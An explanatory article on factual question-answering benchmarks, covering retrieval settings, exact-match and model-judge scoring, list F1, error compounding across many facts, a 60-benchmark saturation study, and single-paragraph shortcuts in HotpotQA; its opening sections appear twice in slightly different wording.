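# Factuality benchmarks whose questions need dozens of documents, and why saturated question-answering benchmarks mislead

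## What a factual question-answering benchmark measures

A factual question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Each item consists of a question, a reference answer (the answer or answers that the benchmark's makers treat as correct) and a scoring rule that turns the model's reply into a number. The headline score is usually the average of those numbers. The same average can mean quite different things, depending largely on whether the model could look anything up and how the rule treats replies that are only partly right, or right but worded differently.

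Two older benchmarks show what an item looks like. The first, *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), took real queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short period, and kept those for which a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. An annotator saw the question and that one page, marked the paragraph or table that held the answer, and then marked the short answer inside it. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" the short answer is "jet-black". Each annotation took 80 seconds on average. The questions are natural in that people asked them to learn the answer, but the procedure limited how much of the page an answer could draw on. If the page held the information only in scattered paragraphs, the annotator marked the question as having no answer there.

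For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and only then searched for evidence documents, meaning pages or passages that hold a fact needed for the answer. One question is which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). They kept a document if it contained the answer's wording, even though it might not answer the question. On the Wikipedia part, a person working from the documents got about 80% right, and the best program at the time got 40%.

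### What the model may consult

Natural Questions and TriviaQA both came with documents, and the original task was to find the answers in them. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, gave their model only the questions, without the documents. They called this closed-book question answering, after exams that don't allow notes, because the model can use only what it retained from training. Their best model scored 35% on Natural Questions and 52% on TriviaQA's development questions, each about six points below the best system in their comparison that could look things up.

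In other settings, the model can use documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate program fetches documents for the question and places them in the model's input before it answers. A search agent runs its own searches, reads pages and decides when to stop. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes the usual loop, in which the model writes out a thought, takes an action such as a search or a page visit, and receives the result, called an observation. The loop repeats until the model's action is to give its final answer. In oracle retrieval, the tester gives the model all the evidence documents, so the model doesn't search and the benchmark tests only its reading and reasoning.

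How much the setting matters is clearest when the model and the questions stay the same. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, wrote 824 questions, a set called FRAMES, each of which needs between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles, and tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on them in several ways:

| What the model had | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question (closed-book) | 41% |
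| Four articles chosen by keyword matching | 47% |
| Articles from five rounds of its own queries | 66% |
| All the needed articles (oracle) | 73% |

Keyword matching helped so little because the four articles it retrieved covered only 15% of what the questions needed. The five rounds of queries are only partway to a full search agent, which would choose how many rounds to run. In the oracle row, the model got 27% of the questions wrong even though it had all the information it needed. Around 80% of those failures involved calculation, tables or a last step such as converting a year into Roman numerals.

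These figures are from 2024, and newer systems score much higher. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* gives 90.6% for its search agent on the same benchmark, above what Gemini 1.5 Pro scored with perfect documents. An oracle score is therefore a ceiling for one model at one time, and a poor guide to how hard the questions will be for later models.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

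The oldest scoring rule is exact match. A program puts the reply in lower case, strips out punctuation and articles, and counts it as correct only if the result is identical to a reference answer. Roberts and colleagues read 150 replies that exact match had marked wrong and found that 40 were right. The reference for one question was "Kate Mulgrew", and the model had given the actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. Other replies were correct answers missing from the reference list. Another 17 replies were to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when they were asked or which article they were about.

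Exact match underrates some systems more than others, which changes their ranking. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, graded the answers of 12 systems to 301 Natural Questions items by hand. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which tended to reply in whole sentences, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. Systems built to produce short phrases gained 13 to 22 points. A second version of InstructGPT, which was given some worked examples first, ranked next to last by exact match and first by human judgment.

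Most recent benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. The FRAMES judge was instructed to ignore exact wording and check whether the reply contains the vital facts of the reference answer. Its verdicts matched those of human graders 96% of the time.

Judges grade much more accurately when they have the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It measured each judge's agreement with the program on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. A tiny model that only had to compare each reply with the reference scored 0.97. A model roughly 400 times larger scored 0.72 when it had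 to decide for itself whether the reply was correct, and 0.98 when it was given the reference.

The drawback is that a faulty reference can make the judge grade answers incorrectly. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts behind a sample of answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA items. Exact match had rejected about 82% of the correct answers, and a yes-or-no model judge had rejected about 20%. The judge's rate is still high, mainly, it seems, because the reference lists were incomplete or outdated. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked wrong by the dataset's labels were factually correct. I would not assume the 20% rate applies to newer benchmarks with carefully checked answers.

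## What a factual question-answering benchmark measures

A factual question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use it to compare language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Each item has a question, a reference answer (the answer or answers that the benchmark's makers treat as correct) and a scoring rule that turns the model's reply into a number. The headline score is usually the average of these numbers. The same average can mean different things depending on whether the model could look anything up and how the rule treats replies that are partly right, or right but worded differently.

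*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), an older benchmark, used real queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short period. It kept those that returned a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator saw the question and that one page, marked the paragraph or table that held the answer, and then marked the short answer inside it, which took 80 seconds on average. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" the short answer is "jet-black". People had asked these questions to learn the answer, but the procedure limited how much text an answer could draw on. If the page held the information only in scattered paragraphs, the annotator marked the question as having no answer there.

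For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looked for evidence documents, meaning pages, tables or passages that hold a fact needed for the answer. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). They kept a document if it contained the answer's wording, which does not guarantee that the document answers the question. On the Wikipedia part, a person working from the documents answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and the best program at the time answered 40%.

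### What the model may consult

Natural Questions and TriviaQA both came with documents, and the original task was to find the answers in them. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, gave their model only the questions, so it had to answer from what it retained from training. They called this closed-book question answering. Their best model scored 35% on Natural Questions and 52% on TriviaQA's development questions, each about six points below the best system in their comparison that could look things up.

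Other settings give the model access to documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a separate program fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A search agent runs its own searches, reads pages and decides when to stop. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes out a thought, takes an action such as a search or a page visit, receives the result (an "observation"), and repeats these steps until its action is the final answer. In oracle retrieval, the tester gives the model all the evidence documents, so the test measures only its reading and reasoning.

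The effect of the setting is clearest when the model and the questions stay the same. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, assembled 824 questions, a set called FRAMES, each of which needs between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles, and tried Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on them in several ways:

| What the model had | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question (closed-book) | 41% |
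| Four articles chosen by keyword matching | 47% |
| Articles from five rounds of its own queries | 66% |
| All the needed articles (oracle) | 73% |

Keyword matching helped so little because it rarely found the right pages. The four articles it retrieved covered only 15% of what the questions needed. The five rounds of queries fall short of a full search agent, which would choose how many rounds to run. In the oracle test, the model got 27% of the questions wrong even though it was given all the information it needed. Around 80% of those failures involved calculation, tables or a final step such as converting a year into Roman numerals.

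By October 2025, Alibaba's search agent scored 90.6% on FRAMES, according to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*. That is well above Gemini 1.5 Pro's score when it was given perfect documents. Such an oracle score is therefore a ceiling for one model at one time, and a poor guide to how hard the questions will be for later models.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

The oldest scoring rule is exact match. A program puts the reply in lower case, strips punctuation and articles, and counts it as correct only if the result is identical to a reference answer. This rule can reject correct answers. When Roberts and colleagues read 150 replies that exact match had marked wrong, they found that 40 were correct. For one question, the reference answer was "Kate Mulgrew", and the model had given the actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. Other replies were correct answers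 missing from the reference list.

Exact match underrates some systems more than others, which can change their ranking. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded by hand the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from Natural Questions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which tended to give long answers, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. The ten older-style systems gained only 13 to 22 points when graded by hand. InstructGPT with some worked examples in its input ranked next to last by exact match and first by human judgment.

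Many recent benchmarks therefore use a model judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. FRAMES instructed its judge to look past exact wording and check whether the reply contained the vital facts of the reference. The judge's verdicts matched those of human graders 96% of the time.

Models judge replies much more accurately when they have the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared judges on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. A very small model that only had to compare each reply with the reference reached 0.97. A model roughly 400 times larger reached 0.72 when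 it had to decide without the reference whether the reply was correct, and 0.98 when it had the reference.

However, a model judge that grades answers against a reference repeats any errors in that reference. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts behind a sample of answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA items. Exact match had rejected about 82% of the correct answers. A yes-or-no model judge had rejected about 20% of them and accepted only about 3% of the wrong ones. Incomplete reference lists seem to explain much of that 20%, since the paper estimates that about 30% of the answers the dataset labelled wrong were factually correct. The answers came from systems of 2023 or earlier and some references were out of date, so the rate may not hold for newer benchmarks. Still, a judge of this kind measures whether an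 answer agrees with the benchmark's reference answers, even where those are wrong or incomplete.

### Scoring a list

Many questions have a set of items as their answer, so a reply can be partly right. For example, if the correct answer has 10 items, a model might give 8, of which 6 are right.

- Precision is the share of the items the model gave that are correct: 6/8, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of the correct items that the model gave: 6/10, or 60%.
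- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.
- The strict success rate is the share of questions whose whole answer is right, with nothing missing and nothing extra. This reply adds nothing to it.

F1 uses the harmonic mean so that a model can't get a high score by doing well on only precision or only recall. A model that gives a single safe item out of the ten has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but F1 is 18%.

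Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, work out these figures for each question and then average over the benchmark, and the averaging hides something. Imagine one model that gives the reply above, 6 right out of 8, on every question. Another gives a perfect list on two questions out of three and nothing correct on the third. Both have an average F1 of 67%. Their strict success rates are 0% and 67%, and anybody who needs complete lists would want to know which model they had. (Older papers also use "F1" for the overlap in words between a reply and a reference. That is a different quantity, and the two are not comparable.)

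Lists are hard for judges to grade too. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) gives the example of a reply that has "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots", puts the items in a different order and includes one made-up item. Exact match marks the whole reply wrong, while a model judge that sees the whole list at once tends to pass it because most of it looks plausible. *ListQA* instead pairs each item with the reference item it most resembles, has the judge rule on one pair at a time, and counts any leftover items in the reply as wrong. Under this scoring, no model answering closed-book and without extended reasoning reached an F1 of 37% on 9,045 questions whose answers have 3 to 10 items each. Supplying the Wikipedia page behind the question raised every model's score by a wide margin.

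### From one page to dozens

The 2017 TriviaQA paper noted that the best models often came close to human performance within months or a year of a new dataset's release. Benchmarks have continued to saturate, meaning that the top models score near the maximum and the differences between them are no longer statistically significant. One response was to ask questions that no single passage answers. For example, a FRAMES question asks who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won best actor. The model has to find the year of DiCaprio's win, subtract sixteen, and then look up the costume design winner.

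*MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) compares the average number of Wikipedia pages needed to answer a question in six benchmarks. The average is 1 for Natural Questions. It is 2.0 for HotpotQA and 2.6 for MuSiQue, which were both built to make models combine facts. It rises to 7 for FanOutQA, 13 for QAMPARI and 43.3 for the paper's own benchmark, MoNaCo. A few very large questions raise MoNaCo's average, and its median is 12. Even a simple-looking question can be very large. "What was the youngest team in the NBA in 2021?" takes 550 pages because answering it requires the players' ages.

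### How errors add up

With so many facts behind one answer, small error rates stop being small. Suppose that an answer is right only if all N facts behind it are right, that the model gets each fact wrong with probability ε, and that the errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a fully right answer is then (1 − ε)^N, a formula that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives for reasoning in steps. Taking one fact per page gives the following:

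| Facts needed | Each right 95% of the time | Each right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 43 | 11% | 65% |

To have a 90% chance of getting all 43 facts right, a model needs about 99.8% accuracy per fact, or roughly one error in 400. The bottom row also shows why long questions can separate models that short ones cannot. Two models with 95% and 99% accuracy per fact are only 4 points apart on a test of single facts, and a few faulty reference answers could blur that difference. Their chances of getting all 43 facts right are 54 points apart. The scoring rule matters just as much. If the 43 facts are the items of a list, the weaker model has an expected recall of 95% but only an 11% chance of a perfect answer.

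Both assumptions can fail. Some answers stay correct even when one fact is wrong. For example, a team's average age barely changes if one player's birthday is off by a month. Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A model might find the right table 95% of the time and copy all 43 facts from it correctly, and get every fact wrong the rest of the time. Each fact would be right 95% of the time, as before, but so would the whole answer.

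Research on long outputs suggests that the formula can be either too pessimistic or too optimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that it is too pessimistic, because a model's reliability depends on a few decisions and the rest of the text becomes more predictable as it gets longer. Their argument concerns the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, so it does not apply directly to facts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested repetitive tasks with one correct output and found that accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than independent errors would predict. For a model that behaves this way, a per-fact error rate measured on short questions would be too optimistic. Data from WideSearch, a benchmark of large tables in which every cell must be right, provide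 a more direct test for factual searches and are discussed later.

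## A study of 60 benchmarks: what saturation is and what goes with it

A benchmark can rank models only when the differences between their scores are larger than the noise in those scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this idea into a single number and calculates it for 60 benchmarks, nearly half of which are saturated by that measure. The calculation takes only a few lines of arithmetic, which explain much of what the study found.

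### Choosing the benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 technical reports and similar documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. A search of highly cited papers added only two candidates. They dropped benchmarks that use images, have unclear scoring or lack up-to-date results, then added a few to fill gaps, for example among multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the test answers are public.

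The final set includes Natural Questions and TriviaQA, along with tests of mathematics, coding, translation and other tasks. It includes none of the benchmarks built on long searches. The selection favours popular benchmarks, as the paper acknowledges, so the share found to be saturated does not represent benchmarks in general.

### Saturation, stagnation and the index

The paper distinguishes saturation, in which the top models are statistically tied near the highest score anyone can expect, from stagnation, in which they are tied well below it. Stagnation can end. According to Akhtar and Reuel's (2026) slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, began to separate models again after an architectural advance. The definition of saturation leaves out human performance because human scores are often missing or unreliable, and models that have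 all passed the human level may still differ.

The saturation index uses only the best model's score (s₁), the fifth-best model's score (s₅) and the number of questions (n). Scores are fractions between 0 and 1.

1. Replace n with an "effective" number of questions, n^0.5. A test with 10,000 questions counts as 100.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^0.5].
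3. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Calculate the index: S = exp(−R²).

If the top five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. The paper labels values below 0.01 very low, then low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high beyond that. The paper uses the fifth model because most of the leaderboards list only five to seven recent, capable models, so going further down would bring in outdated ones.

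Two examples show how the index behaves. The first is an imaginary benchmark that models have nearly mastered, and the second is MoNaCo, with the scores that Wolfson and colleagues reported when they released it.

| | Nearly mastered | MoNaCo at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Best and fifth-best score | 95% and 93% | 61.2% and 55.0% |
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,315 |
| Effective questions (n^0.5) | 32 | 36 |
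| Standard error of the gap | 6.0 points | 11.6 points |
| R | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Index | 0.89 (high) | 0.75 (high) |
| Index with all the questions counted | 0.03 (low) | 0.00003 (very low) |

Both benchmarks count as highly saturated, although the best model on MoNaCo was nearly 40 points short of a perfect score. With the full number of questions, the standard error of MoNaCo's gap falls from 11.6 points to 1.9, so a difference of 6.2 points is clearly more than noise.

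### What the index measures

The index depends heavily on the square root in step 1. Akhtar and colleagues introduced it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full counts the largest would always have tiny sampling errors and look unsaturated. The square root makes the index less dependent on size, but it is a convention with no basis in sampling theory, and a test with 100,000 questions can detect very small differences.

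Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the convention. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18%) kept the same label. When they compared the best model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% kept the same label. They point out that most changes were between neighbouring labels, though the examples above move by two and three. I think the order is worth taking much more seriously than the labels.

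The formula also uses the best score so far in place of the highest possible score, so the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are about 79%. The paper calls this stagnation, but LiveBench is still in the "very high saturation" group.

If anything, the formula tends to give a higher saturation index to benchmarks with middling scores, because s(1 − s) is largest at 50%. If MoNaCo's best model had scored 95%, with the same 6.2-point gap and number of questions, the benchmark's index would have been 0.39 instead of 0.75.

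The index is not a significance test either. The paper separately counts two models as tied if R is below 1.96, the usual 95% threshold, which corresponds to an index of only 0.02. Most of the "low" range therefore covers benchmarks whose top five models the paper's own test cannot separate. One of these is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from many disciplines. The paper says that this benchmark still separates models well, but its index is 0.22 and its R is only 1.23. With all 2,500 questions counted, R is about 8.7, which supports the paper's verdict better than the index does.

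Having the answers to individual questions allows better estimates of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores cuts the variance of the gap by a third. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller. Miller also notes that the s(1 − s) formula, which suits answers that are either right or wrong, tends to overstate the error for scores that give partial credit, such as F1. Both points suggest that the index exaggerates the noise in MoNaCo's scores.

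However, questions about the same passage are not independent, so a test with many of them provides less information than its question count implies. On DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on far fewer passages, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. That is equivalent to having about 1,000 independent questions, whereas the square-root rule would give 98.

For factual question answering, it helps to read the index alongside the top score, as Majumdar (2026) did with the same data in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Natural Questions and QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation, were also highly saturated, but their top scores were well below perfect. SimpleQA, a set of short questions about single facts, had high scores and less saturation. Majumdar's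 explanation is that ambiguous questions limit how well any model can do. Incomplete lists of reference answers, which Natural Questions is known to have, would produce the same pattern, and the index can't distinguish between the two explanations. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) raises a similar objection to the whole approach, that comparing leaderboard scores does not directly diagnose what in a dataset causes saturation.

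### What goes with saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 14 at 0.9 or above. A different definition of saturation can give a very different count. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) treated a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best and median models was below 0.05, and excluded only four benchmarks from its collection for that reason.

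Akhtar and colleagues name age and test-set size as the most consistent predictors of saturation. The raw trend with age is weak and not statistically significant. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were saturated, against 55% of those more than 60 months old, and the mean saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. Age still had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the recorded properties. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but it fits many properties to only 60 benchmarks, so that figure is a poor guide to how well it would predict saturation in new ones.

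The paper suggests that scores converge over time because developers keep optimising against a fixed target, but it notes that the data do not identify the cause. Older benchmarks were also written to challenge weaker models, which might alone explain the trend.

The link with test-set size is partly built into the formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. With scores fixed at 95% and 93%, the index falls from 0.97 with 100 questions to 0.89 with 1,000, 0.70 with 10,000 and 0.33 with 100,000. The finding is therefore unsurprising, but it still supports the sound advice that a benchmark needs enough questions for the differences between models to exceed the noise.

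The study's most quotable results are about safeguards that did not seem to help:

- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks that keep their test answers hidden were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, though. Even if exactly two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The paper says that this result rejects the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, which is too strong. Four benchmarks could not have revealed anything but an enormous effect.
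- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks with free-form answers did not differ meaningfully from the 28 with a fixed set of options. This is the best-supported of the three, because the groups are of similar size and did not differ significantly in age.
- **Untemplated questions.** The 14 benchmarks that generate questions from templates did not differ significantly from the other 46 (p = 0.10). With a group of 14, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

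Age confounds other comparisons. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, and the paper attributes the gap to that. I am not sure age can explain the whole gap, because the saturation index rises so little with age. Benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong reference answers, were also more saturated, and about 21 months older. Their problems may be documented because people have had more time to find them.

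Expert-written questions are the only design choice described in the abstract as slowing saturation. Benchmarks with such questions, including the paper's example, ARC-AGI, were less saturated than others of comparable age. However, the groups differed significantly in age, and the paper says that age remains a confounder. Citation counts had no significant association with saturation once the analysis controlled for age.

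### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark measures a clearly defined skill well, a cluster of models near the ceiling means that they have learned the skill, and the makers can retire the benchmark. But problems such as contamination, where benchmark questions or answers leak into training data, can produce the same high scores. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the study's annotations list contamination as a known problem for this benchmark. Finding out how much of the score is skill would require testing the same models on new problems of the same kind.

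Akhtar and Reuel think the worst case is a saturated benchmark with known validity problems, because it makes people falsely confident that a question about a model's abilities is settled. They are particularly concerned about regulation, where official lists of benchmarks often cannot be updated as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

### Whether the scoring is to blame

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that much of the problem of saturation comes from pass/fail scoring, although the usual response is to write harder questions. They rescored published results from benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing and running code. They ranked the agents in tiers, which are groups of agents that can't be distinguished by their benchmark results.

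One of their complaints is that pass/fail scoring is too coarse. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, the top ten agents were within 3.6 points of one another and formed a single tier. Each solved only 76–80% of the tasks, so scores had stagnated well below the maximum. The tests that decide whether a fix works were also unreliable. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes, while neighbouring agents were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

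Their other complaint is that pass/fail scoring gives no credit for beating the reference solution. The clearest evidence comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better program earns a higher score, with no fixed right answer. Dong and colleagues scored the same runs in four ways and calculated a version of the saturation index that compares models task by task, much as Miller recommends:

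| Scoring of the same ALE-Bench runs | Tiers in the top ten | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Official contest score | 3 | 0.07 |
| Pass/fail against the median human | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 1 | 0.93 |
| Graded credit, including above the median human | 3 | 0.03 |

A single pass mark separates only models whose ability is close to it. Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, and pass/fail scoring at that level gives them all the same score. Partial credit below that level does not help separate the best models, because they rarely score below it. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the newer models into two tiers, but it gave 89% of the older models zero on every task.

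The proposed score is 0 for a result that matches the baseline, 1 for one that matches the reference, and at most 3 for one that beats the reference. For a quantity J, such as a contest score, it equals log(J/J_baseline) / log(J_reference/J_baseline), capped at 3. The logarithm gives equal percentage improvements equal weight, and the cap prevents one unusual task from dominating the average.

The case is much weaker outside ALE-Bench. On SWE-fficiency, where agents speed up existing software, partial credit below the reference helped most. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the top models well, and graded credit made the ranking less clear (the index rose from 0.10 to 0.73). Dong and colleagues say that credit above the reference is informative mainly where models have outgrown pass/fail scoring.

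### How far this carries over to factual questions

A benchmark can give a program extra credit for running faster than an expert's program, but factual question answering has no obvious equivalent. If the reference answer correctly names a film's star, a model can't give a more correct one. Similarly, a list with every item and no extras already has the maximum F1 of 100%. A model can improve on an incomplete reference list by finding a missing item, but the usual scoring counts that item as a mistake.

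Partial credit below the reference carries over, at least for answers with several parts. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, uses a grid of 64 cells for each task and scores each cell 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. By default, a figure within 10% of the reference gets full credit, and a figure further off gets half if its sign and direction are right.

How much this helps depends on how good the models are. The table uses the earlier example of answers that need 43 facts, with independent errors, and compares the strict success rate with the graded score, which is the average share of facts that are right. The last column shows how many questions the strict score needs to separate two models as confidently as the graded score does.

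| Accuracy per fact | Wholly right answers | Questions needed by the strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 0.01% and 1% | about 160 times as many |
| 95% and 99% | 11% and 65% | about a third more |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 96% and 98% | about the same |

When almost no answers are entirely correct, strict scoring loses nearly all the information about how close each model came. Graded credit, which counts the mistakes in each answer, can therefore make a factual benchmark informative when its strict scores are close to zero. It cannot do this for a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, because a faulty answer then usually has only one mistake, and counting mistakes adds almost nothing. Graded credit also helps less if the errors are not independent.

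Some evidence suggests that partial credit can still be useful when overall scores are high. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) tested eight models on Vietnamese school examinations and found that total marks barely distinguished the top models, but the marks they lost on partly right answers still did. No scoring rule can distinguish models on questions that they all answer perfectly, so the only remedy within the benchmark is to replace those questions. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), all twelve models correctly answered 143 of the 406 questions on Indian financial regulation.

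Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately. On one benchmark, they found a sevenfold difference in how much text agents with tied scores processed and produced per run. Search agents could also be compared by how many searches and pages they need for a correct answer, although this would measure efficiency and would not change their ranking by accuracy.

The record of how a model reached its answer may be more informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took only tasks that models had solved correctly and had a model judge compare their records in pairs. These comparisons predicted the models' performance on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assumed every new model was as good as the average earlier one. The tasks were in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, so records of factual searches may not be as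 informative. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, because it had been calibrated on models that did not do this.

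## HotpotQA and MuSiQue: two-document questions that one document could answer

A question that draws on two pages should be impossible to answer from only one. HotpotQA, from 2018, and MuSiQue, from 2021, are two widely used benchmarks that try to meet this requirement. Their questions are called "multi-hop", where a hop is one step from a fact to the next. Within a year of HotpotQA's release, two research groups had shown that many of its questions can be answered in one hop. MuSiQue removed many of these shortcuts, but later models could still draw on what they had memorized from Wikipedia.

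### How HotpotQA joins two pages

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) made most of the roughly 113,000 questions in *HotpotQA* from links between Wikipedia articles. They took pairs of articles in which the first paragraph of one links to the other, showed both first paragraphs to a paid online worker, and asked the worker to write a question that requires both. These are called bridge questions because one subject connects the two steps. About a quarter of the questions instead compare two things of the same kind, such as two bands by their number of members.

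The paper's opening example asks for the earlier band of a musician in Mother Love Bone, who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. It has two steps:

1. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies the musician as Andrew Wood, who died days before the album's planned release.
2. The paragraph on another album, *Return to Olympus*, gives Wood's earlier band, Malfunkshun.

In the standard setting, the model receives ten paragraphs. Two are the "gold" paragraphs from which the worker wrote the question, and eight are distractors, which share words with the question but should not help answer it. In a harder setting, the model must search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The paper's own system scored 59% in the standard setting and 34% in the harder one, while a human worker scored 91%. Unless marked as exact match, scores in this section are the older kind of F1, which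 measures word overlap.

Yang and colleagues checked 100 sampled questions and estimated that one paragraph was enough to answer about 6% of them. Their opening example suggests that the estimate was too low. The *Return to Olympus* paragraph identifies Malfunkshun's singer as Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", and mentions his death in 1990. A reader could answer correctly from that paragraph alone, without knowing what "Apple" was.

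### Answering from a single paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer, then gave the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This system scored 67%, while the best published system at the time scored just under 70%.

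People could do it too. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions with one of the two gold paragraphs missing and scored 82%. Another group, who saw all ten paragraphs, scored 87%. To find out why the missing paragraph mattered so little, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

| Type of question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. Several universities appear in the paragraphs. |
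| Weak distractors | 35% | The government post of the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film. Only one actress with such a post appears. |
| Redundant clues | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company has only one founder. |
| Only ever had one step | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison. |

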